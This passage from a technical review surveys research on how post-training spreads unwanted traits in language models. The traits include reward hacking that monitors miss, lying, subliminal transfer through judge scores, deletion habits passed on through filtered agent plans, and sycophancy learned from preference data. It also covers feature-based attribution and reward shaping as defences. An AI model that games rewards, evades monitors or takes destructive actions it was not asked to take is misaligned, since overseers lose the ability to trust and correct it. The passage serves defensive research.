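| Version of the model | Lies before coding practice | After bug-fixing tasks | After hackable tasks |
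|---|---|---|---|
| Rules assigned by the constitution | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Rules derived from loyalty to America | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

The bug-fixing tasks also increased lying. For the version with assigned rules, the increase was about 60% as large as the one between the first and last columns, and for the other version it exceeded the increase between those columns. A developer who saw only those two columns would probably blame the hacks for the extra lies. Each version had only one run on the bug-fixing tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

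Training on the bug-fixing tasks did not increase harmful actions in a test of agents under pressure. After either kind of training, the models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions no more than 0.5% of the time. Any harm from ordinary practice was therefore limited to particular kinds of behaviour.

One possible explanation is that further training makes the model forget its character. The models' trained preference for American companies also weakened after the bug-fixing tasks, which fits this explanation. Forgetting could also explain the rise in gaming on School of Reward Hacks, because the character training had lowered it. It explains the lies less well, because by the end of the character training the rate of lying had already returned close to the original gpt-oss-20b's rate. Forgetting alone should not have raised it much further.

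A separate experiment in the same study gives clearer evidence of forgetting. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In a control run, they replaced these problems with harmless ones. The character-trained models still became more willing to answer harmful requests in this form, but their rate rose only to about the 8% that gpt-oss-20b had shown before any of this training. Training on harmless problems seems to have removed much of the protection that the character training had added, even though there were no harmful rollouts for a filter to remove.

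Character training also affected how easily monitors could find hacks when the environment rewarded them. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 61% of the character-trained models' hacks when it couldn't see their reasoning, compared with 86% of gpt-oss-20b's after the same hackable training. Two stronger monitors caught most of every model's hacks there, but on a second benchmark all three monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks. The gap on the second benchmark largely disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model had hacked. The character-trained models seem to have hacked tasks where cheating is harder to recognize, rather than hidden it better on the same tasks.

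## Traits carried by a judge's scores

Most of the rollouts discussed so far contained something a careful reader could connect to the unwanted behaviour, such as a rigged test or reasoning about one. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which a reader would find no such connection. Researchers first demonstrated this in distillation, where a student model is trained to imitate a teacher's outputs. More recent experiments are closer to reinforcement learning, and in the latest, the student learns only from its own text and a judge's scores.

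### Learning a preference from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a copy of a model a trait by prompting or fine-tuning it. This copy, the teacher, then generated unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences. The researchers discarded any output that broke a strict format and fine-tuned the original model, the student, on the rest. When the teacher had a prompt telling it to love owls, the student became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. It also named owls more often than a student trained on number lists from a teacher without that prompt.

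Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also spread through written reasoning about math problems, even though the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and appeared harmless. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers saw no sign of them when they checked by hand.

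The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This dependence on the base model suggests that the effect does not come from information in the numbers that any model could learn from.

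Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. If a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. A simple case shows why. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the rates at which the outputs change with each weight. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

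$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta_S\cdot\delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student can't move against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the gap between their outputs then mostly reflects their different starting points. It also requires δ to be small and the step to follow the ordinary gradient. Even then, the theorem gives only the direction of the student's movement and doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough to acquire a particular trait.

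The researchers found a similar effect in a small network. The student learned to classify handwritten digits by imitating a teacher, although it trained on no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the ten classes.

### A prompt that acts like a vector

The theorem compares two sets of weights, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that has the student's weights and loves owls only because of a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers an explanation of this case based on steering vectors, which are directions that make a trait more or less likely when added to a model's activations. The study computed a teacher vector by averaging how the prompt changed the model's activations, and a student vector from how fine-tuning changed them. The two vectors pointed in similar directions.

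Interventions suggest that these vectors account for most of the trait's transfer from teacher to student. When the researchers kept the teacher's prompt but removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations, a student trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, the student did acquire the trait. In a trained student, undoing the change along the student vector removed over half of the acquired behaviour.

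The account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers compared how often the teacher vector made the original model name the animal with how often a trained student named it, and found a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated preferences, and students did not acquire a preference for those animals. Students learned to imitate even random vectors, but this had no recognizable effect on their preferences.

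It is less clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) calls it reliable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which researchers fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose procedure is not public. It also lists positive results for the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. Its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common kind of adapter, which fits the earlier finding that the effect did not appear when all the weights were trained. The effect may therefore be less of a concern for a developer who trains all the weights on a teacher's text.

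### Unsafe habits in filtered trajectories

An agent's actions could also pass a habit to a student trained on them. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts rather than archive or suspend them. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", or that named a destructive tool. They fine-tuned a student on the rest and tested it on ambiguous tasks where deletion was possible but not requested.

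They also trained students on plans from two other teachers, to separate the deletion habit from the general effects of distillation. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | First action destructive, single turn | Episodes ending in destruction, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
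| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Some of the single-turn effect comes from a planning style unrelated to deletion. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that committed to an action immediately, and their students copied this style. In the multi-turn test, where a student could look up information before acting, the two control students mostly stayed close to the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not.

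A language model audited the filtered plans and found one more destructive plan among 1,200, which called a tool for purging records. Removing that plan did not reduce the average effect. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, because the three students of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials.

The filter itself may have passed on information. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and for some prompts it left none. Dang and colleagues suggest that the set of surviving prompts could carry the habit even if every remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also transferred in larger models where the filter kept most of the data. The researchers could not identify what carried it.

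### A teacher that only gives scores

In these experiments the student imitated text that the teacher had written. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, removed this part of the channel by using on-policy distillation. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher reports only how likely it would have been to write each token. Training minimizes

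$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_S}\left[\sum_{t}\log\pi_S(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log\pi_T(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where π_S is the student and π_T the teacher. This resembles reinforcement learning with a reward for every token, which is high when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does.

Fine-tuning on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport had made the teachers misaligned. Their students started as aligned models and trained on either ordinary requests or problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset. The table shows how often students of Llama 3.1 8B teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers. The original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

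| Training method | Ordinary requests | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's full token probabilities on those responses | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

When the prompts were ordinary requests, misalignment therefore transferred at least as well through scores on the student's own text as through the teacher's text. Answers to such requests can include slightly bad advice, so some of this training may have reinforced faults that a reader could have noticed. This is harder to argue for mathematics problems, where the misalignment rate still more than tripled.

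In a separate comparison, Askin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter out the student's misaligned rollouts before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the rollouts. After three passes through the data, students trained with the filter were as misaligned as those trained without it. The filter did not help because the teacher's scores on the remaining rollouts still pulled the student towards the teacher.

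### One score per rollout

A judge in GRPO gives the student only one number for each rollout, whereas on-policy distillation gives it a separate signal for each token. The experiment by Kim and Choi, introduced earlier, tested whether a trait could still pass from the judge to the student through these scores.

The student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 0.12 and 0.34. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, with a system prompt or fine-tuning that made it prefer one of two animals. The reward was the log-likelihood the judge assigned to the list. Lists that broke the format or contained either animal's name received the lowest reward in their group. Training lasted 80 steps, with 32 groups of eight rollouts per step.

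Students also change for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, for example because they learn the format or write more typical lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, from the same starting weights and with the same prompts. For instance, one student's judge loved sloths and the other's loved lemurs. If B is again the average gap in log-probability between the two names, here "sloth" minus "lemur", the transfer is

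$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

In one set of eight pairs, B fell by 0.59 on average under the sloth-loving judge and by 0.77 under the lemur-loving judge, so S was +0.09. Both groups of students moved towards lemurs, but those with the sloth-loving judge moved less. Someone who saw only that group might conclude that the sloth-loving judge had taught its students to prefer lemurs.

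The experiment had 48 conditions, called cells, which combined two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two cells because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. This left the 46 mentioned earlier, each with between 8 and 28 pairs of students. The 17 positive results hold at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth cell narrowly missed this threshold, and all 18 effects were in the judge's direction. The cells share students and test questions, so their results may not be independent. With a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between cells, ten pass a looser 10% threshold.

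The researchers seem to have updated all of the student's weights. If so, this kind of transfer doesn't depend on an adapter.

### Where a trait can get lost

By the first-order expression given earlier, the difference between the two students after one step is approximately

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d_i k_i,\qquad d_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_i^{\text{sloth judge}}-A_i^{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

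so the two judges must disagree about rollouts, and their disagreement must favour rollouts that move the student's preference. Kim and Choi use this to divide the process into four stages.

In emission, the judge's animal affects its scores. In 45 of the 46 cells, judges with different animals disagreed more than judges with the same animal but a different prompt wording or fine-tuning run. Judges scoring invented words favoured letters from their own animal's name, and judges scoring numbers differed in the size of number they favoured.

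The transfer seems to depend more on the animal's name than on the judge's opinion of the animal. Judges told to hate an animal had largely the same preferences about number size as judges told to love it. Six cells were retrained with different prompts. Transfer occurred in five of them when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate the animal, and in two when it was only given text about the animal.

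The researchers also gave both judges the same words and reversed only the attitudes, as in "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." Emission fell to a fifth or less of its previous level, and the remaining transfer was no longer clearly different from zero, so it is unclear how much of the effect, if any, comes from the judge's preference.

In absorption, the judges' disagreement aligns with the student's k_i. This alignment correlated with transfer at about 0.5 across the 35 cells where the researchers could average it over eight versions of each judge. But the cell with the strongest positive alignment showed no clear transfer.

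In the transfer stage, these small pushes accumulate over training. They can also cancel out, because the student's k_i and its rollouts keep changing. In some cells the alignment appeared only during training, and in others it reversed.

Students often did not reach the behaviour stage, in which a change in the probability of an animal's name affects the student's answers. The average S in the 18 cells was 0.035, so the likelihood ratio between the two names differed between the students by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If the two names were equally likely for one student, the split for the other would be about 51.7% to 48.3%.

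The researchers sampled answers in 12 cells. In two of them, the student's choice shifted toward the judge's, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither change remained significant after correction for the number of tests. One reason the answers changed so little is that a name can take several forms. For example, training might raise the probability of lowercase "sloth", while the student usually capitalizes the start of its answers.

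### Removing the difference between judges

In two cells, Kim and Choi also changed the reward directly by training on the average of both judges' scores for each rollout, which kept everything the judges agreed about. Both students in a pair then had the same reward, so no systematic difference between them should have remained. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the students moved about as far from their starting point as before. This confirms that the earlier difference came from the scores and not from some other feature of the paired runs.

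Doubling the difference between the judges did not reliably increase transfer. Replacing each group's scores with their ranks did not detectably change transfer, so a judge's ranking of the rollouts is enough to carry the trait.

The effect was not detectable when the judge was a different model from the student. The researchers repeated all 46 cells with judges from the other model family, and none showed established transfer. None of 16 combinations with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges did either, including those with judges from the student's own family. These judges' animals still affected their scores, but on different rollouts. S averaged 0.002 with other-family judges (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 when the student's own model was the judge.

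This is reassuring for developers who use a separate model as a judge, as in the filtering experiments described earlier. The researchers also used only rewards based on the likelihood of the text. A judge that scores text out of ten would produce many ties, so it might pass on its traits less strongly.

### Rudeness and harshness

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer would not want. They prompted one judge to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the 12 cells had 40 pairs of students.

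At the end of training, six cells showed established shifts, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The largest was in Qwen students that wrote invented words for a judge that loved being harsh. A judge's harshness or rudeness changed how likely the Qwen students were to describe themselves the same way, but the choices implied by those likelihoods moved by at most one percentage point.

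The tests measured how students described their own manner, with answers such as "I am harsh", not whether they became harsher towards users. The judges' prompts also differed in an adjective, so the doubt about names and preferences applies here too.

### What a filter can't read

At the first step, both students in a pair have the same weights and prompts, so their rollouts come from the same distribution. Even a perfect reader could not tell from a rollout which judge would score it. The only difference is in the advantages, which are not part of the text that a filter checks. The filter can discard some rollouts, but the same judge still ranks the rest. In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, the model's focus on tests was visible in its reasoning.

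Once training has changed the students, their lists may differ slightly in letters or number sizes, but a developer would normally have no second student for comparison. One cell contained a readable clue early in training, when between 13% and 18% of the lists included words such as "squishy" or "slithery", which were more common when the judge loved slugs. The other 17 effects are still established when this cell is excluded.

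A developer could instead examine the judge before training. Kim and Choi propose sampling rollouts from the starting model and scoring them with two versions of the judge, one told to have a disposition and one told to have the opposite disposition. This lets the developer measure emission and absorption. The method requires a list of dispositions to test, and it seems to show what would happen if the judge had one of them, not whether it already does.

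The measurements are also weak predictors of individual cases. In the dispositional cells, they identified three that did not transfer and the initial direction of the others. But across the 46 animal cells, a classifier based on absorption was 57% accurate at predicting whether transfer would be established, compared with 61% for always predicting that it would not.

If a judge looks risky, the developer could fine-tune it again with a different random seed. For one pair of animals, this changed S from −0.093 to +0.092, in line with the change in absorption. Choosing a prompt wording by its absorption did not work. The wording with higher absorption produced more transfer in only three of 12 comparisons. Subtracting the starting model's own likelihood from the reward did not prevent transfer either.

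Averaging the scores of two judges with different animal preferences removed the difference in both cells where the researchers tried it. They did not try this with dispositions such as rudeness, and a developer would need to know which disposition to cancel. Using a judge built on a different model doesn't require that knowledge, and the experiments with other judges support this approach, at least for animal preferences in students of this size.

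## Finding the internal features that training reinforces

A developer who can't tell which rollouts taught a behaviour might still be able to identify which concepts the rewards favoured. Researchers do this by reading features from the model's activations and looking for those that are more active in high-scoring text than in low-scoring text. The same concept can appear in thousands of rollouts, so this method pools evidence that would be too weak in any single rollout. It can also detect concepts that the model represents internally but doesn't write down.

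### Weighting a feature by the advantage

Suppose a model writes four rollouts for a programming problem, and one of its features responds to mentions of the test cases. The numbers here are invented:

| Rollout | Advantage | Feature activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Second | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Third | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |

The mean of the products is 0.35. It is positive, so the rewards favour rollouts in which the feature is active. For a group of G rollouts, the score of feature f is

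$$s_f=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,a_{i,f}$$

where a_{i,f} is the feature's average activation in rollout i. A feature with the same activation in all four rollouts would score zero, because the advantages sum to zero.

The score resembles the earlier first-order expression for ΔB, with the activation in place of k_i. But k_i measures how much a behaviour would change if the rollout became more likely, whereas the activation only measures how strongly the concept was present.

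In this example the correlation between activation and advantage is 0.99, but that doesn't show that mentioning the tests earned the reward. The successful rollouts might have been longer, and longer rollouts might mention the tests more often. Training could still reinforce the mentions, because they are part of the rewarded text. The correlation also doesn't show that the feature produces the behaviour that worries the developer. If the successful rollouts were hacks, suppressing the feature might leave the model still hacking but no longer mentioning the tests. Nautiyal had a similar problem with gradient scores, which could reflect a response's fluency instead of its effect on the behaviour.

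With so few rollouts, a feature can also match the reward by chance. The two highest activations of a feature unrelated to the reward would fall on the two successful rollouts one time in six. An SAE can have over 100,000 features, so a researcher needs many groups to identify the ones related to the reward. Features may also be hard to separate. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that rollouts for the same prompt have similar gradients because they share much of their structure. If so, a single update could strengthen many features together.

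### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

This calculation is simpler for preference data. If we treat a pair of responses as a group of two, with advantages of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, a feature's score is half the difference between its activations in the two responses.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used such differences to predict what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it. They studied the widely used method of direct preference optimization (DPO), with data from Dolci, the open dataset used to train OLMo 3. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with supervision on another part of Dolci.

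The researchers first ran a sparse autoencoder (SAE) over both responses in every pair. SAEs often split one concept into several narrow features, so they clustered features that tended to be active together. They then sorted the pairs by topic, using the summed features of both responses. They ignored which response was preferred, because using that information here would have made the later comparison circular.

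For each pair i and feature cluster m, they computed a number u_{i,m}. A feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise, and u_{i,m} is the average over the cluster. They then compared the pairs on topic k with all the others:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in \text{topic }k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin \text{topic }k}[u_{i,m}]$$

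A large positive value means the preferences favour concept m more strongly on this topic than elsewhere. Comparing u with zero instead would have misled, because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

For each difference, the researchers calculated an effect size and ran a Welch test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They also split the data in half and kept only the differences that had the same sign in both halves. This check is weak because a difference due only to chance would pass half the time. GPT-5-mini then described each cluster from examples, and the researchers also read examples themselves.

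A second version of the pipeline first groups prompts by their features, then looks for concepts that distinguish the preferred responses to each group. This can reveal, for example, whether the preferences reward refusing only dangerous requests or also harmless requests for advice.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training. The first version's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). The second version's predictions explained 58%, perhaps because many of its prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts came from the training dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method predicts behaviour on other kinds of prompts.

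The pipeline also turned up some pairs that the developers of a model would probably not want. In some, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and after DPO the model did worse on standard tests of resistance to such requests. But it also refused fewer harmless requests, so training seems to have made it less inclined to refuse in general. The second version of the pipeline found pairs that rewarded flattering replies to speculative physics questions, questionable fan fiction, knowledge of benchmark datasets, and links in answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviours became more common after DPO. (The researchers also tried to stop the model from learning some of what they had found, with mixed success.)

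### Testing whether a feature controls behaviour

Researchers can test whether a feature causes a behaviour by changing its activation and seeing how the model responds. Wang and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, using versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. They trained an SAE on the original model's activations, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, a method they call model diffing.

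The SAE had 2.1 million features. The researchers measured each feature's average activation on the 44 questions they use to test for misalignment, and selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these in turn:

$$h' = h+\alpha\, d_f$$

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, d_f is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. They adjusted α so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

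The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of causation than the rise in activation alone. The feature could also serve as a warning sign, because its activation sometimes revealed that training was causing misalignment before the researchers' ordinary tests did.

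In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another copy on good advice from the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out in the comparison.

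In each model, they took the features whose activation differed most between the two copies and used descriptions of those features to choose 25 to 39 that seemed relevant. Of the 126 features chosen across the four models, 25 made a model misaligned when used for steering. Steering with one of these, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

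The size of a feature's change did not predict how well steering with it worked, and the descriptions were more useful. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with random features from the same lists of large changes. The highest misalignment rate each random feature could produce without too much incoherence averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. A developer who ranked features only by how much training changed them could spend a lot of time on features that hardly affect the behaviour.

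Steering also left some doubt about which features fine-tuning had used. The features that most effectively caused misalignment when steered in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably remove it when steered in the fine-tuned versions of those models. A feature can therefore cause a behaviour when steered without being the reason a particular model has it.

### Text that activates a feature without teaching the behaviour

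A natural next step would be to remove the training text that most strongly activates a harmful feature. In a related test, Vetter and colleagues looked for text that might teach misalignment. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked a million web documents by average activation. The top documents often concerned villains, domination or manipulation, while sarcasm features activated on mocking writing about many subjects.

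Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it didn't reliably make the models misaligned. For three of the features, the researchers turned documents into answers to suitable questions, using GPT-4o-mini to remove web formatting while preserving the content and tone. The highest misalignment rate after this change was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

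The approach worked better when GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With random documents, the misalignment rate was 4.0%, so the content of the chosen documents mattered. Either the question-and-answer format or the fact that a language model wrote the text also mattered, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

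This is a reason for caution when filtering rollouts by feature. A text can strongly activate a feature, and even make it more active after training, without teaching the behaviour that the feature controls. In the notation used earlier, a high a_{i,f} doesn't guarantee a high k_i. The mismatch may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own rollouts and they already have the format of its answers.

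### From a behaviour back to the training pairs

Retraining gives a more direct test of whether activations can identify the data responsible for a behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) ran this test on OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released its data and intermediate checkpoints. After DPO on 378,341 pairs, the model was more likely to comply with a harmful request if the request came with a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It complied with 7.6% of such requests, while the model before DPO almost never did.

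For each of 150 prompts of this kind, the researchers took a harmful response r_1 from the model after DPO and a harmless response r_0 from the model before it. They ran both responses through the earlier model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted. They did the same for the preferred and rejected responses, r_d^+ and r_d^−, in each training pair d:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(r_1)-\bar a(r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(r_d^+)-\bar a(r_d^-)$$

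A pair's score is the cosine similarity between v_d and the average v_behaviour over the 150 prompts. A high score means the preferred response differs from the rejected one in much the same way that the harmful response differs from the harmless one. Adding the average vector to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with up to 29% of harmful requests that had an extra instruction, so the vector captures something that can cause the behaviour.

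Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-scoring pairs and trained again. They compared this with two other ways of ranking the pairs, one based on gradients and the other on a language model's judgement of how toxic each response was. The table shows how often the retrained models complied with the harmful requests:

| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
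|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Language model's toxicity ratings | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Activation differences | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by activation differences reduced the behaviour by 63%, without reducing the model's scores on mathematics or instruction following. Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 using gradients and $500 using the language model. Each figure in the table apparently comes from one retrained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

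The researchers achieved a larger reduction, of 78%, by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing those pairs. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced the compliance rate, from 7.6% to 5.0%, so some of the improvement did not depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered the model's mathematics score.

Most of the highest-scoring pairs contained a harmful request, a preferred response that complied and a rejected one that refused. A reader could have recognized these pairs, and the language model's toxicity ratings worked best when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. But with activations, the researchers could discover the behaviour without knowing what to look for. They grouped prompts and training pairs with similar activation differences and found several changes caused by DPO, including this one.

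### A signal spread across the dataset

The same method failed on a behaviour with no obvious examples in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model could answer correctly, then replied with one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after DPO on Dolci.

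Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a mistaken user in any of them. The preferred responses also did not agree with users more than the rejected ones did. The difference seems to come from the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. By the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

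Training only on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the models' rates. As with the judges in the previous section, a trait passed to the model through a contrast that a reader wouldn't notice in the text.

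Blank and colleagues then ranked the data using Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. A poor ranking could explain this, but another experiment suggests that the signal was spread across the data. Training on about 75,000 random pairs by the two Qwen models, less than 30% of the dataset, was enough to make the model as sycophantic as training on the full dataset did.

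These results also show that a search for features can miss a behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues searched Dolci's preference data too, but found few clearly sycophantic responses apart from those about physics. Llama-3.1-8B already scored high on the general sycophancy tests they used before DPO, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer who relied on the search alone might not have expected OLMo 3 to become so much more likely to give in to objections.

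GRPO doesn't use responses from two different writers, so sycophancy wouldn't spread in quite this way. The comparable case in GRPO would be a concept that has a small positive score in almost every group of rollouts. Filtering would work badly there too, because no small set of rollouts would be responsible. OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement stayed about the same during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO.

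### Features in reinforcement learning rollouts

None of the feature analyses described so far used online reinforcement learning. Two of the studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues, examined supervised fine-tuning, and the other three examined DPO. Xiao and Aranguri say that nobody has tested their method on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence from reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini for bad advice, characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" appeared more often in its written reasoning than when they rewarded it for good advice. The evidence is indirect because they looked for these personas in the text rather than with an SAE.

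Other researchers have applied SAEs to reinforcement learning for different purposes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a fixed SAE to study the question in its title. Shu and colleagues, whose method for selecting PPO responses appeared earlier, trained a small SAE with only 32 features on vectors representing the responses. GPT-5 labelled each feature from the 15 responses that activated it most. Such labels can describe broad differences in reasoning or formatting, but 32 features are probably too few to isolate a rare exploit.

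The closest thing to the advantage-weighted score comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, who compare features in correct and incorrect rollouts during GRPO training. Their aim is to make models more accurate by giving different tokens in a rollout different amounts of credit. For each token, they measure how closely its SAE features match those of tokens in the other rollouts for the same question. They then compute

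$$S=\rho\,(s^+-s^-),\qquad \rho=\frac{2\min(C,I)}{C+I}$$

where s⁺ is the token's average similarity to correct rollouts, s⁻ is its average similarity to incorrect ones, and C and I are the numbers of each. The factor ρ reduces the score when nearly all the rollouts are correct or nearly all are incorrect. They normalize S and add it to the token's ordinary advantage. On three models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, this improved average results by up to 6.63% on mathematics and 5.57% on programming.

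These gains suggest that comparing features within a group can be informative while the policy changes. But Zhao and colleagues did not look for unwanted concepts, and their method relies on the grader to decide which rollouts are correct. If hacks pass the grader, features typical of hacks will raise a token's score. A hack that is the only success in its group gets no score of its own, because there is no other correct rollout to compare it with. The first exploit to appear on a problem that the model can't otherwise solve would therefore get no feature score.

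## Using feature readings to change rewards or select rollouts

Zhao and colleagues fed their feature comparison back into training to make a model more accurate. A developer with a feature or probe for an unwanted concept could similarly use its readings to discourage that concept, either by adjusting the reward or advantage or by choosing which rollouts to keep.

### Where the score enters

Suppose a probe gives rollout i a score s_i between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more of the unwanted concept. The developer could subtract the score from the reward before computing advantages, shrink the advantage afterwards, or drop every rollout that scores above a threshold τ:

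$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda s_i,\qquad A_i'=(1-s_i)\,A_i,\qquad \text{keep } i \text{ only if } s_i\le\tau$$

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies each option to the earlier group of four attempts, which had rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. It uses invented probe scores, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

| Where the score enters | Hack (score 0.9) | Honest success (0.1) | First failure (0.3) | Second failure (0.1) |
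|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward | −0.11 | +1.65 | −0.99 | −0.55 |
| Advantage | +0.10 | +0.90 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Decision to keep, made before computing advantages | none | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

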